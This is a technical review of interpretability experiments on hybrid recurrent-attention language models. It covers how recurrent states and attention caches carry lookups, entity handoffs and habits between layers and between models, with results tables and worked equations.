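In *Translating KV Caches Between Hybrid-Attention Language Models*, Kvedaras and Rasymas (2026) found that copying the recurrent state from one model to another can transfer habits. They converted the attention cache of Qwen3.5-27B for use in Qwen3.8-27B, a newer model with the same layout, and copied the recurrent state unchanged. Qwen3.8 could then continue a conversation that only Qwen3.5 had read. On a set of conversational questions, Qwen3.5 normally starts 32% of its answers with a space, and Qwen3.8 never does. With the copied state, Qwen3.8 started 28% of its answers with a space. Applying a linear correction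 to the state eliminated these leading spaces.

In the other direction, Qwen3.5 refused 6 of 100 requests for an access code hidden in a long text. It never refuses these requests when it has read the text itself, but Qwen3.8 sometimes does. The cache also came from Qwen3.8 in this case, so the state may not be the only cause.

If the state influences behaviour this much, it should be possible to adapt a model by changing the state alone. *S0 Tuning* (2026) does this by freezing all the weights and training only the recurrent layers' initial state.

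### Words that were never in the list

Afendulev and colleagues also tested what the state keeps of a list when the model can't look up its items. They borrowed a test from psychological research on false memories. The context is a list such as "bed, rest, pillow, dream, blanket", and the model has to answer whether the exact word "sleep" was in it.

With both stores, Qwen3.5-4B never output "yes" for a word that was absent from the list. With only the state, it output "yes" for 98% of the words in the list, 87% of absent words closely related to the list, and 10% of unrelated words. Falcon-H1-3B did so for 45% of the related absent words and almost none of the unrelated ones. The state therefore contains a good deal of evidence about which words occurred, even though the same models scored zero on the lookup tasks.

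A linear memory could easily make this kind of error. Suppose each listed word stores the signal "in the list" under its own key. A query then returns that signal with a strength equal to the sum of its overlaps with all the keys. If the query for "sleep" has an overlap of 0.3 with each of nine related words, the total is 2.7, whereas a listed word with no related words around it returns only 1. Softmax attention exaggerates differences between scores. If its scores are ten times the overlaps, one exact match outweighs nine partial ones by

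$$\frac{e^{10}}{9\,e^{3}} \approx 122 .$$

This is only a sketch, because Gated DeltaNet's update rule removes some of the overlap between keys. But it shows how a memory can add up many weak matches in a way that hides whether there was an exact one.

The other test uses compound words. For example, the list contains "sunflower" and "moonlight", and the question is whether it contains "sunlight". The table shows how often models with only the recurrent state answered yes.

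| Word in the question | Qwen3.5-4B | Qwen3.5-9B | Falcon-H1-3B | Qwen3.5-27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absent, but both parts in the list | 32% | 17% | 15% | 52% |
| Absent, first part in the list | 18% | 8% | 6% | 50% |
| Absent, second part in the list | 5% | 3% | 4% | 52% |
| Absent and unrelated | 10% | 3% | 1% | 20% |
| In the list | 53% | 27% | 30% | 59% |

Afendulev and colleagues conclude that the state keeps the parts of words but loses the information about which parts belong together. The results for the three smaller models partly support this, since they wrongly accepted words with two matching parts more often than words with only one. However, this effect is much weaker than the effect for related words, and Qwen3.5-27B was as likely to accept a word with one matching part as a word with two. The models also accepted real list words more often than recombined ones, so the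 state keeps some information about whole words.

### How recurrent layers direct a lookup

Zeng and colleagues studied the lookup itself with a task that has eight pairs such as "mango=wood". They start the model's answer with "The value of mango is", so the next token has to be the value. They call each group of consecutive recurrent layers a block, so Qwen3.5-9B has eight blocks of three layers. Two of these have distinct roles in the lookup, the Encode block (layers 0 to 2) and the Address block (layers 16 to 18). The Address block comes just before what they call the reader, layer 19, which is the attention layer where retrieval first appears.

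To find out what the Encode block does, they changed an entry from "apple=red" to "apple=yellow" and replaced the block's output for "yellow" with the output it had produced for "red". The model gave the original value in 98% of such cases. Replacing only the changed word's input vector produced the original value every time, so the block had added nothing essential to the word's identity. When they replaced the whole block with a fixed linear map applied to each token separately, accuracy on the task stayed at 100%, although perplexity on ordinary text rose from 10.6 to 44.7. For this lookup, then, the Encode block only needs to pass on which token is at each position, without carrying information between tokens.

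The Address block works at the end of the prompt. Copying its output there from one prompt into another with the same dictionary but a different question redirected the answer in 97% to 99% of cases, depending on how Zeng and colleagues had written out the dictionary. The reader's attention also moved to the entry needed for the first prompt's question. Copying any other block's output had no effect, and neither did copying the Address block's output at the dictionary's positions.

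The Address block mainly affects the reader's query rather than the dictionary's keys. Zeng and colleagues tested the two separately by computing the query without the block while keeping the normal keys, and then the reverse. In the intact model, the correct entry gets about 230 times as much attention as a typical other entry. When the query was computed without the block, the ratio fell to about 4, and the reader's top choice was right only about half the time. When the keys were computed without the block, the ratio was still about 120, and the top choice was always right.

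To test whether this information comes from the recurrent state, they ran both prompts up to the second-last token, copied the states of layers 16 to 18 from one run to the other, and let the second run process its own last token. The answer followed the copied state in 99% of cases. Copying the states of the Encode block or of the block just before the Address block had no effect. Replacing the Address block's input at the final position while keeping its original state also had no effect. The information therefore came through the Address block's recurrent state.

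This is strong evidence about where the signal is, but not about long-range memory. The partial answer repeats the key two tokens before its end, so the state only has to carry the key a short distance.

Because both prompts have the same dictionary, the copied state could contain the answer rather than the key. This is unlikely, because the reader's attention shifted and no answer was readable from the layers below the reader. Repeating the swap with two different dictionaries would settle the question. If the state carries only the key, the model should look up that key in the dictionary of the prompt that receives the state.

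A smaller edit could show which part of the state matters. *WriteSAE* (Young, 2026) replaces the model's update for one token with a learned matrix of the same shape. In tests on one head in each of three layers of Qwen3.5-0.8B, the replacement disturbed the model's output less than deleting the update did in 92.4% of 4,851 cases. A similar edit in Zeng and colleagues' task could remove what the model stored at the word "mango" and leave the rest of the state alone. The learned replacements did no better than chance in the head that Young tested in Qwen3.5-4B, but deleting an update doesn't require them.

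### Why removal and transplanting disagree

Qwen3.5-9B still answers correctly without the Address block, even though removing it cut the reader's attention to the correct entry from 83% to 6%. Two later attention layers, 23 and 27, compensate. The recurrent blocks after the Address block give these layers a weaker signal about which key to find.

Some invented numbers show how both results can be true. Suppose the Address block adds 10 to a later reader's score for the requested entry, the other blocks add 2, and the other seven entries score 0. Without the Address block, the requested entry's share of the attention is

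$$\frac{e^{2}}{e^{2}+7} \approx 51\% .$$

Each of the others gets about 7%, so the model still picks the right one. In a transplant, the Address block instead adds 10 to the wrong entry, while the requested one keeps its 2. The wrong entry then gets

$$\frac{e^{10}}{e^{10}+e^{2}+6} \approx 99.9\% .$$

Qwen3.5-9B can do without the block when it is removed, but it follows the block when a transplant makes the block's signal conflict with the others. Models with less redundancy can't do without it. Removing the block lowered accuracy to 13% in Qwen3.5-0.8B and to zero in Granite4.0-1B, a small hybrid from IBM.

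The Encode block shows the opposite pattern, probably because the last token is the same in both prompts. If the block mostly passes on the identity of each token, its output at that position should be nearly the same too. The block contributes to the lookup at the positions of the keys and values.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends combining transplants with ablations and with control transplants of unrelated states, partly because several circuits may do the same job. Here, a researcher who ran only the ablation might have concluded that the Address block was irrelevant.

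### Exchanging blocks between Qwen3.5 and Granite

Zeng and colleagues then tested whether another model family could use the same signal. IBM's Granite-4.0-H models have four attention layers among 40, and their recurrent layers use Mamba-2 instead of Gated DeltaNet. In the notation used earlier for matrix states, and leaving out some scaling factors, the two update rules are

$$\text{Mamba-2:}\quad H_t = \alpha_t H_{t-1} + k_t v_t^\top,$$

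$$\text{Gated DeltaNet:}\quad H_t = \alpha_t\,(I-\beta_t k_t k_t^\top)\,H_{t-1} + \beta_t k_t v_t^\top .$$

*LinearKV* (2026) explains that Mamba-2 fades everything in a head's state by the same factor, while Gated DeltaNet treats some directions differently from others. For example, if the state holds the value (3, 1) under the key (1, 0), a new token may bring the value (7, 7) under the same key. With $\alpha_t = \beta_t = 1$, Mamba-2 adds the two values to get (10, 8), while Gated DeltaNet erases the old value first and gets (7, 7).

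Because the families represent information differently, Zeng and colleagues fitted linear maps to convert one model's internal vectors into the other's, without changing either model's weights. Copying the Address block's output from Qwen3.5-0.8B to Granite4.0-1B redirected 98% of answers, and copying in the other direction redirected 91%.

They also replaced the block itself, so that a block from one family processed the other family's prompt. As controls, they removed the block, replaced it with a linear map, or inserted the other family's block with its recurrent output set to zero.

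| Block taken from | Inserted into | Foreign block | Best control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | Granite4.0-1B | 92% | 28% |
| Granite4.0-1B | Qwen3.5-0.8B | 95% | 30% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Granite4.0-7B | 94% | 18% |
| Granite4.0-7B | Qwen3.5-9B | 46% | 35% |

The controls test whether the trained linear maps learned to do the lookup themselves. The maps evidently didn't, except perhaps in the last row, where the gain is small. In that test, Zeng and colleagues cut off Qwen3.5-9B after layer 19 so that later readers couldn't compensate. The cutoff alone lowers accuracy to 75%. Granite4.0-7B also uses two Address blocks with an attention layer between them, and the transplanted version lacked that layer.

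Recurrent states are partly interchangeable between models in the Qwen3.5 family. Villani had the 4-billion-parameter model read the first 4,096 tokens of a book and the 9-billion-parameter model predict what came next. Copying the recurrent state unchanged gave better predictions than using a learned conversion. The states have the same shape in both models, but the models have different weights, so copying wasn't guaranteed to work. Similar training may have led the models to use the state in similar ways.

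### Several Address blocks in larger models

Zeng and colleagues repeated the removal and transplant tests on six Qwen3.5 models. The table gives averages over the different ways of writing the dictionary.

| Qwen3.5 model | Address blocks | Accuracy after removal | Answers redirected by transplant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8B | 1 | 6% | 99% |
| 2B | 1 | 41% | 100% |
| 4B | 1 | 94% | 70% |
| 9B | 1 | 92% | 98% |
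| 27B | 5 | 100% | 98% |
| 35B-A3B | 3 | 34% | 75% |

In the four smaller models, one Address block guides three readers, because attention passes the query from the first reader to the later ones. This doesn't happen in the two largest models, where each Address block guides only readers that come after it, and transplanting any single block doesn't change the answer. In the 27-billion-parameter model, all five blocks have to be transplanted together to change it. Testing the blocks one at a time would wrongly suggest that none of them directs the lookup.

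The larger of these two models, 35B-A3B, is a mixture of experts that uses 3 billion parameters per token. It has several Address blocks but depends on them far more than the 27-billion-parameter model does. Total size therefore doesn't predict how well a model works without these blocks.

### Carrying the question without the answers

The two studies are compatible because they intervene at different times. Afendulev and colleagues empty the recurrent state before the model reads the question. If the model has only the cache, the recurrent layers can still read the key in the question and build a query, which attention can use to find the value. If it has only the state, the recurrent layers may build an equally good query, but the cache doesn't contain the value. Zeng and colleagues intervene after the model has read the question, when the state already carries the key and the dictionary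 is in the cache.

The cache-only scores of 89% and 98% for Qwen3.5-4B don't show that attention retrieves information without help from the recurrent layers, because those layers lost only what they had stored from the context.

Afendulev and colleagues' layer tests on Qwen3.5-4B fit this explanation. Retrieval failed when they kept the cache of only the lower half of the attention layers. The three readers that Zeng and colleagues identified in this model, layers 19, 23 and 27, are all in the upper half.

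If the state carries the question, emptying it after the model has read the question should do much more damage. Kvedaras and Rasymas ran a similar test on Qwen3.8-27B. They gave the model an empty recurrent state and a converted attention cache that covered the whole prompt, including the question. The model retrieved none of the needles, but it retrieved all of them when it also received the state. This result agrees with the explanation but doesn't prove it, because the model had lost more than the key. On a set of conversational questions, 237 of its 300 answers began with a new system message instead of a reply.

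In *Tail-Replay*, Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026) reused Qwen3.5-4B's attention cache of a long text but emptied the recurrent state before the model read the rest of the prompt, including the question. The model scored 85% on needle retrieval at 8,000 tokens and 79% at 16,000, close to Afendulev and colleagues' result for dictionaries. On variable tracking, which requires following a series of assignments through the text, it scored only 33% and 24%, compared with 100% for the normal model.

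The state evidently helps with variable tracking but probably doesn't store the old assignments. When Liu and colleagues rebuilt the state from only the last 5% of the earlier text, the scores for needles and variable tracking both returned to 100%. With 16,000 tokens of text, that is about 800 tokens, too few to contain most of the needles. *Just Let Linear States Forget the Distant Past* (2026), a later paper by the same group, rebuilt the state from an even smaller sample, four token positions out of every 64. For Qwen3.5-4B, 128 positions were enough to meet the paper's target of 90% of normal quality.

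A state built from recent text can still contain older information indirectly. Liu and colleagues replayed saved vectors from the residual stream, and attention may already have added distant facts to them. In these tests, the model didn't need a direct record of the distant text in its recurrent state.

The recurrent state still mattered a lot in Villani's experiment. When the larger model received only the converted attention cache, it gained just 12% of the benefit of reading the book itself. Adding the converted recurrent state and convolution inputs closed about 80% of the remaining gap. Continuing a book requires information about the current place in the sentence and the scene, and recent text can supply much of that.

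Combining the two interventions would test the explanation directly, but neither study does this. An investigator could use two prompts with different dictionaries and different questions, and combine the cache from prompt A with the recurrent state from prompt B just before the answer. If A asks about "mango" and B asks about "ginger", the model should give the value of "ginger" from A's dictionary if the explanation is right.

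### When the entry has left the window

All the models in these experiments have global attention, so every dictionary entry stays in the cache. A hybrid with local attention would lose distant entries. For instance, *Gated DeltaNet-2* (2026) describes a hybrid that combines a close relative of Qwen3.5's recurrent layer with an attention window of about 2,000 tokens. If the door code were 5,000 tokens back, the recurrent layers in such a model might build a perfect query for it, but attention would find no matching entry.

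The state-only condition resembles this situation, but as with Lee and colleagues' masks, a low score in a model trained with global attention is weak evidence about how local hybrids perform. After suitable training, Samba and SWAX did retrieve single items from far outside their attention windows.

The state of a local hybrid may also carry a language or a persona past the window. How far either would carry is unknown, because Afendulev and colleagues used short contexts and Liu and colleagues' benchmarks didn't test for either. RecurrentGemma would be a good model for measuring this. One could put a language instruction and a small dictionary several thousand tokens before the question, then swap the recurrent state between two such prompts that ask for different languages. The swap should happen more than one window after the instruction and dictionary, and more than one window before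 the question. If the state carries the instruction, the language of the answer should change with the swap, whether or not the model can still produce any of the dictionary's values.

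## Following a computed answer from recurrent layers to attention

In the dictionary experiments on Qwen3.5, the question contained the key, so the recurrent layers only had to retain a word they had just read. Other questions leave out the key, and the model has to work it out first. Suppose a text states that the ball belongs to Alice and that Alice is in the garden, then asks where the ball is. The model has to identify Alice, the bridge entity, before it can find the garden. In *The Key Handoff*, Kale, Baser and Vishwanath traced the second lookup, from Alice to the garden, through twelve models. Five are hybrids that alternate recurrent and attention layers, including RecurrentGemma-9B. Two are Falcon-H1 models, which run both kinds in parallel in every layer, and the other five are transformers.

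### The crossed transplant

At the final token of the prompt, the residual stream might contain the name Alice, the position of the fact about her, or the finished answer. If copying the stream into another prompt changes the output, any of the three could be responsible. Kale and colleagues distinguished them by using pairs of stories in which each would produce a different answer.

The question in the first story, the donor, is where the ball is. The ball belongs to Alice, and row 14 of the donor's list of facts places her in the office. The question in the second story, the recipient, is about a pen, and the right answer is the bedroom. The recipient's 17 facts also place Alice in the garden, Bob in the kitchen and Carol in the hall. Bob's location is in row 14. The researchers copied the residual stream at the final token, just before a chosen layer, from the donor's run into the recipient's.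 The recipient's run then continued with its own attention cache and recurrent states.

| What the copied stream contributes | Place it should favour |
|---|---|
| The finished answer | Office |
| The bridge entity, Alice | Garden |
| The position, row 14 | Kitchen |
| None of these | Hall (the reference) |

Write $\Delta\ell(c)$ for the amount by which the transplant changes the model's score for place $c$ before softmax. The three effects are

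$$\kappa = \Delta\ell(\text{garden}) - \Delta\ell(\text{hall}), \qquad \pi = \Delta\ell(\text{kitchen}) - \Delta\ell(\text{hall}), \qquad \alpha = \Delta\ell(\text{office}) - \Delta\ell(\text{hall}).$$

Here $\kappa$ is the entity effect, $\pi$ the position effect and $\alpha$ the answer effect. Subtracting the change for the hall removes anything that raises or lowers all places alike. An entity effect of 1.13, for example, means that the transplant multiplied the odds of "garden" against "hall" by $e^{1.13}$, or about 3.1. The places swap roles from pair to pair, so a general preference for "garden" doesn't count toward the effects. In 97% of the pairs, the donor's question can't be answered from the recipient's text, because that text doesn't say where the ball's owner is. Copying over the word "ball" therefore isn't enough to produce "garden".

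The position effect is there because transformers sometimes find an entry by its place in a list. *Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) used similar pairs of prompts on nine transformers. With 20 entries, position controlled the answer for the first and last entries but accounted for only about 20% of the behaviour in the middle, where the models relied more on the words themselves. An experiment that did not separate the two signals could give different results depending on the fact's place in the list.

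The names and places are a readable version of the main task, which used arbitrary three-letter codes and two-digit numbers. A second version used people and apartment numbers, and a third used objects, owners and places. Most experiments used 200 generated stories. To qualify, a model had to answer at least 60% of the unmodified prompts correctly. Guessing among the seven candidate answers would be right 14% of the time.

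### Where the entity becomes an answer

Kale and colleagues repeated the transplant before every layer to see what the rest of the model could do with the stream at each depth. Nemotron-H-8B has 52 layers, of which four are attention layers, 24 are Mamba-2 layers and the others are feed-forward layers. A linear classifier could first read the bridge entity from the stream around layer 29, an attention layer. The entity effect then grew until the input of layer 40, the last attention layer. Across layer 40, the entity effect fell sharply and the answer effect rose sharply. A stream transplanted before that layer mostly made the recipient look up Alice, while one transplanted after it mostly made the recipient repeat the donor's "office".

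The table shows the same step in the five alternating hybrids on the codes-and-numbers task. The values after the layer are calculated from the reported drops.

| Model | Attention layers | Layer with the largest rise in $\alpha$ | $\kappa$ before it | $\kappa$ after it | Attention's share of the rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-H-8B | 4 | 40 | 1.13 | −0.62 | 95% |
| Nemotron-H-4B | 4 | 40 | 0.66 | −0.46 | 94% |
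| Granite-4.0-H-Micro | 4 | 35 | 1.07 | −0.31 | 96% |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 6 | 33 | 1.06 | 0.16 | 88% |
| RecurrentGemma-9B | 12 | 29 | 0.83 | 0.37 | 96% |

For the last column, let $\Delta_l = \alpha_{l+1} - \alpha_l$ be the change in the answer effect across layer $l$. Attention's share is

$$\frac{\sum_{l\,\in\,\text{attention}} \max(\Delta_l,\,0)}{\sum_{\text{all } l} \max(\Delta_l,\,0)} .$$

In all twelve models, on every task they qualified for, the entity effect was largest just before the layer with the biggest rise in the answer effect. In the three models at the top of the table, that layer is the last attention layer, and the entity effect disappears completely. In the others, more attention layers follow and some of the effect survives. The name is still present after the drop, since the linear classifier could pick it out of three candidates in 62% to 86% of the stories, but the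 remaining layers lose the ability to use it.

The first step, from the ball to Alice, also seems to need attention. In all five alternating hybrids, the classifier improved most at an attention layer. That would happen by chance about once in 40,000 times, or once in 3,000 if the two Nemotron-H models count as one because their attention layers are in the same places.

These shares describe only the last token. By then, the recipient's recurrent layers had already processed all 17 facts and may have shaped the keys and values that attention read. A share of 95% therefore means that attention completes the lookup, but it doesn't show how much the recurrent layers did to prepare the facts.

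### What the recurrent layers hand over

To find out how the entity reaches the attention layer, Kale and colleagues used two donors that differ only in the bridge entity, Alice or Bob. Both have the answer "office" in the same row. During the Alice run, they replaced the final-token outputs of selected recurrent layers with those from the Bob run. They then transplanted the resulting stream into the recipient, where Alice is in the garden and Bob is in the kitchen. If those outputs carry the entity, the lookup should move from the garden to the kitchen.

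They measured how much of Bob's normal entity effect this created and how much of Alice's remained. They compared the recurrent layers that had raised the entity effect most with an equal number that had barely changed it.

| Model | Bob's lookup created | Alice's lookup left | Bob's, comparison layers | Alice's, comparison layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-H-8B (3 layers) | 31% | 10% | 26% | 72% |
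| Granite-4.0-H-Micro (3 layers) | 17% | 8% | 2% | 99% |
| Nemotron 3 Nano (4 layers) | 51% | 30% | 2% | 100% |
| RecurrentGemma-9B (1 layer) | 39% | 70% | 0% | 98% |

The swap weakened Alice's lookup in every model but never fully replaced it with Bob's, perhaps because a stream that mixes the two may not be a good query for either. When the two donors had the same entity but different answers, the swap left the lookup almost unchanged, so general damage can't explain the loss. In Granite, a single recurrent layer (layer 24) accounts for nearly all of the effect. In Nemotron-H, the information is spread over more layers, and even the comparison layers produced a good part of Bob's lookup.

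The swap replaces the outputs of recurrent layers, which depend on both the recurrent state and the current residual stream, so saying that these layers "carry" Alice's name can be misleading. An attention layer may have put the name into the stream a few layers earlier, at the same token, and the recurrent layers may only have converted it into a form the next attention layer could use. In that case, the recurrent layers would not have moved the name from one token to another. For the Address block in Qwen3.5, Zeng and colleagues copied the recurrent state itself, which is better evidence that the state held the signal, though it only had to hold it for a couple of tokens.

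In the receiving attention layer, a few heads produce most of the effect. Kale and colleagues recorded how the transplant changed the output of each of the 32 heads in Nemotron-H's layer 40. They then added only the changes from eight heads, selected on other examples, to the unmodified recipient. This reproduced nearly all of the entity effect. Holding all 32 heads at their original outputs removed it. In Granite, the best eight heads reproduced 69% to 75% of the effect. In all the models they tested this way, the selected heads reproduced more of the effect than any of the random sets of eight.

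Eight heads have to search the recipient's facts to find the garden. Replacing their outputs with those they had produced in the donor's story removed most of the entity effect, so they don't just pass along something they had already computed there.

### A second handoff in Nemotron 3 Nano

The handoff can happen more than once in the same model. Nemotron 3 Nano is NVIDIA's mixture-of-experts hybrid with 30 billion parameters (*Nemotron 3 Nano*, 2025). Its entity effect drops at attention layer 33, builds up again, mostly at recurrent layer 37, and drops a second time at layer 42, the last attention layer.

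Layer 37's contribution is hard to see while layer 33 is receiving Alice's name. Kale and colleagues therefore removed the name from the outputs of the recurrent layers before layer 33, replacing them with outputs from a run in which the question leads to a person without a stated location. Layer 42 still performed a weaker lookup. Replacing layer 37's output as well removed 64% of this remaining lookup, while the same replacement at recurrent layer 39 had no effect. Restoring layer 37's original output recovered 57% of the loss. The intervals are wide (48% to 85% for the loss and 31% to 79% for the recovery), but layer 37 clearly supplies part of what the last attention layer uses.

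### RecurrentGemma-9B inside its window

RecurrentGemma-9B is the only local hybrid among the twelve models. It has 12 attention layers, three times as many as Nemotron-H. Nearly all of the rise in its answer effect still occurs between layers 26 and 31, a range that includes only two of those attention layers. Layer 29 accounts for 76% of the rise.

The appendices of *The Key Handoff* also report that block 28, the recurrent block just before layer 29, nearly doubles the entity effect, from 0.43 at its input to 0.83 at its output. Some of this increase may come from the feed-forward layer that the block also contains. Swapping the block's recurrent output created 39% of Bob's lookup and left 70% of Alice's. The figures were similar, at 36% and 61%, when the researchers passed on only the resulting changes in layer 29's 16 attention heads, so these heads evidently read what block 28 supplies.

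All of this happened within the attention window, which *RecurrentGemma* gives as 2,048 tokens for this model. A row of the main task, such as "Key NOG -> Value CFG", takes up 21 characters with its line break, and seventeen rows plus the question come to roughly 430. The three worked examples come before the facts, so they don't add to the distance. Even if every character were a separate token, the first fact would be far less than 2,048 tokens from the end of the prompt. Attention could therefore read every fact directly, as it can in a global hybrid.

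RecurrentGemma's results therefore show that it uses attention to complete a lookup when attention can reach the fact, which agrees with the ablations of its attention heads. The results don't cover facts that have left the window, but the crossed transplant would be a good way to test them. With several thousand tokens of filler between the facts and the question, attention layer 29 could find the garden only if something had carried the fact into its window. If the answer effect rose at recurrent layers instead, these layers would be completing the lookup themselves. However, the model first has to answer most of the prompts correctly. On the people-and-apartments version it answered only 55% and 53% correctly, too few to qualify, even with all the facts inside the window.

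### Editing the state after the last attention layer

The hybrids in this study have between two and eight recurrent layers after their last attention layer. At the final token, no attention layer can use the output of these layers, so they can add to the answer only by using what is already in the residual stream or in their own states.

Most of them are Mamba-2 layers. With keys $B_s$, values $x_s$, a query $C_t$ and kept fractions $\gamma_r$, as before, their update and read are

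$$H_t = \gamma_t H_{t-1} + B_t x_t^\top, \qquad y_t = H_t^\top C_t = \sum_{s\le t}\Big(\prod_{r=s+1}^{t}\gamma_r\Big)(C_t\cdot B_s)\,x_s .$$

*Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers* (2021) traces this kind of memory to much older associative networks. It describes the state as fast weights, which the network updates as it processes the input, while its trained weights stay fixed.

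To see whether the last recurrent layers actually look things up in this memory, Kale and colleagues changed what it contained. Suppose Alice's key is (1, 0) and Bob's is (0, 1), and the values for "garden" and "kitchen" are also (1, 0) and (0, 1). Ignoring fading, exchanging the two people's places changes the state from

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix} \quad\text{to}\quad \begin{pmatrix}0&1\\1&0\end{pmatrix},$$

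and the same query for Alice, (1, 0), now returns "kitchen" where it used to return "garden".

The model read a test story in which Alice owns the ball and is in the garden. At the final token, the researchers replaced the states of all recurrent layers after the last attention layer, once with states from a control prompt that had the same facts as the test story, and once with states from a prompt that put Alice in the kitchen and Bob in the garden. Both prompts asked about Carol's cup, which is in the hall. If the layers merely reproduced the answer of the prompt that supplied the states, the replacement would raise the score of "hall". If they looked up Alice, "kitchen" would score higher with the second prompt's states than with the control's.

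| Model | Recurrent layers after the last attention layer | Test stories answered correctly | Odds of "kitchen" against "garden" | Odds of "kitchen" against "hall" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-H-8B | 5 | 68% | × 2.7 | × 2.0 |
| Granite-4.0-H-Small | 4 | 78% | × 1.7 | × 1.5 |
| Nemotron-Nano-9B-v2 | 8 | 86% | × 1.5 | × 1.4 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 4 | 84% | × 1.3 | × 1.2 |
| Nemotron-Nano-12B-v2 | 4 | 86% | × 1.0 | × 1.0 |
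| Nemotron-H-47B | 5 | 94% | × 1.0 | × 1.0 |
| RecurrentGemma-9B | 2 | 68% | × 1.0 | × 1.0 |

RecurrentGemma had a slightly easier version with three fewer facts. In four of the seven hybrids, the answers shifted towards the exchanged fact. In Nemotron-H-8B, "kitchen" rose relative to both other places in all 200 stories. The effect also appeared in all four when the facts were written as a paragraph.

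These shifts rarely change the model's first choice, because attention has already put the right answer well ahead. If "garden" leads "kitchen" by 20 to 1, multiplying the odds of "kitchen" by 2.7 still leaves "garden" ahead by more than 7 to 1. The researchers reduced this lead by leaving out the last attention layer's contribution at the final token. The exchange then made "kitchen" replace "garden" as the first choice in an extra 22% of stories in Nemotron-H-8B and 11% in Granite-4.0-H-Small, but only 4.4% in Nemotron-Nano-9B-v2 and 1.4% in Nemotron 3 Nano. The lookup therefore doesn't depend on that attention layer's output.

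Two further checks tested what the layers look up. In the first, the researchers swapped the places of two people who were irrelevant to the question, which changed the odds by a factor of only 1.06 in Nemotron-H-8B. In the second, they moved each fact to a different row to separate the entity from its position. Alice's new place was now in another person's row, and her old row contained a third place. The place stored with Alice gained on the place in her old row by a factor of 1.9 in Nemotron-H-8B and 1.4 in Granite-4.0-H-Small, so the entity matters more than the position.

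The place in Alice's old row also rose relative to "garden", by factors of 1.3 and 1.1. This might be a small effect of position, but it could also happen because the new state no longer links Alice to the garden, which would raise almost any other place relative to "garden".

These layers normally contribute little. Replacing the final-token outputs of Nemotron-H-8B's last five recurrent layers with their averages over other prompts lowered accuracy by 2.5 percentage points, while doing the same to five earlier recurrent layers lowered it by 7.6 points. So the model can retrieve information from the recurrent state after the last attention layer, but attention has usually retrieved it by then.

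### Why three hybrids show no effect

RecurrentGemma's vector state has no keys for a query to match. Suppose its channels add up the places in the story, again with the values (1, 0) and (0, 1). With Alice in the garden and Bob in the kitchen, the total is (1, 1). After the exchange it is still (1, 1), apart from small differences in fading. The exchange can change the state much only if the model has combined owner and place before storing them. Even then, a later token can't choose between sources within a channel.

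A vector state can imitate a matrix state by keeping each entry of the matrix in a separate channel. *Gated recurrent neural networks discover attention* (Zucchet, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2023) showed how to build linear attention exactly from channels with separate updates. The input gate multiplies keys by values, slow channels add up the products, and the output gate multiplies them by the query. For keys and values of $d$ numbers, the basic construction takes $d^2 + d$ channels. Training can find such a solution. A network with 100 channels, trained to imitate a linear attention layer with $d = 4$, ended up using only 14 of them.

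However, the construction needs a large state. RecurrentGemma-9B has 4,096 channels per recurrent layer, which is enough for $d = 63$ if the layer does nothing else. *Nemotron-H* (2025) gives dimensions for its 8-billion-parameter model that imply a state of $8{,}192 \times 128 = 1{,}048{,}576$ numbers in each Mamba-2 layer, 256 times as many. Griffin's gates also differ slightly from the simple multiplications that Zucchet and colleagues assume. RecurrentGemma probably didn't learn an accurate version of this memory in its last two recurrent layers, since its attention could read all the facts anyway. Its result doesn't rule out other kinds of information in those layers, or retrieval from the state in earlier layers.

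Architecture can't explain the other two negative results, because Nemotron-Nano-12B-v2 and Nemotron-H-47B both have Mamba-2 states. Both models also answer the questions well, and the software checks confirmed that the new states were in place. According to *NVIDIA Nemotron Nano 2* (2025), NVIDIA made the 9-billion-parameter model by compressing the 12-billion-parameter one, which involved removing parts of it and training the rest to imitate the original. The smaller model retrieves from its last recurrent states and the larger one doesn't, although both answer 86% of the test stories correctly. Compression might have forced the last recurrent layers to do more work, but NVIDIA also compressed a larger model to make Nemotron-H-47B, which shows no effect.

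The effect also depends on the task. In Nemotron-H-8B, it vanished when room numbers replaced the places, even though the model answered those questions more accurately. One possible reason was that a two-digit number took several tokens, while each place was a single token. Kale and colleagues tested this with single-token numbers and with numbers written as words, but neither restored more than a trace of the effect. It is unknown why these layers can retrieve "kitchen" but not a room number.

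### What transplants add to ablations

The experiment with Nemotron-H-8B's last five recurrent layers also shows how much an ablation's result can depend on the replacement value. Replacing the layers' outputs with their averages lowered accuracy by 2.5 points, but replacing them with zeros lowered it by 19.1. For the five earlier layers, the losses were 7.6 points with averages and 37.5 with zeros. An investigator who used only zeros would have concluded that the last recurrent layers were quite important for the answer.

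Zero has no special meaning for most components, and a model may never encounter it in normal use. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) explains that replacing a value with an average, or with one from another prompt, preserves what is common to all the prompts, such as basic grammar, and removes only what varies between them. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) finds that transplants tend to keep a model closer to its usual states than ablations do. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) considers values taken from other inputs probably the most principled of the common replacements.

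Another advantage of crossed transplants is that the predicted output is a particular wrong answer. Damage can make a model fail in many ways, but there is no reason for damage to favor the garden, which is Alice's location in the recipient and is neither the donor's answer nor the recipient's. The same is true of the kitchen in the memory swap.

Values taken from natural states can still form an unnatural combination. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple example in which all natural states lie within a distance of 1 from the origin. The states (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both natural, but combining the first number of one with the second number of the other gives (1, 1), which is about 1.41 from the origin. Such a state might activate parts of the network that normally play no role, and the output could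 still match the investigator's hypothesis.

Copying the whole residual stream avoids this mismatch within the vector, but it combines the donor's stream with a cache and recurrent states from a different story. Kale and colleagues checked how often their interventions led to unusual states in the model's final layer. The memory swaps did so no more often than unmodified runs, but the check was inconclusive for the basic transplant. It could also miss unusual activity in earlier layers.

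### From fact lists to ordinary text

All the evidence comes from short, artificial stories. Each fact links exactly two things, and the question always requires the same two steps. Real documents refer to people by pronouns and titles, repeat or contradict facts, and rarely make it clear which sentences will matter.

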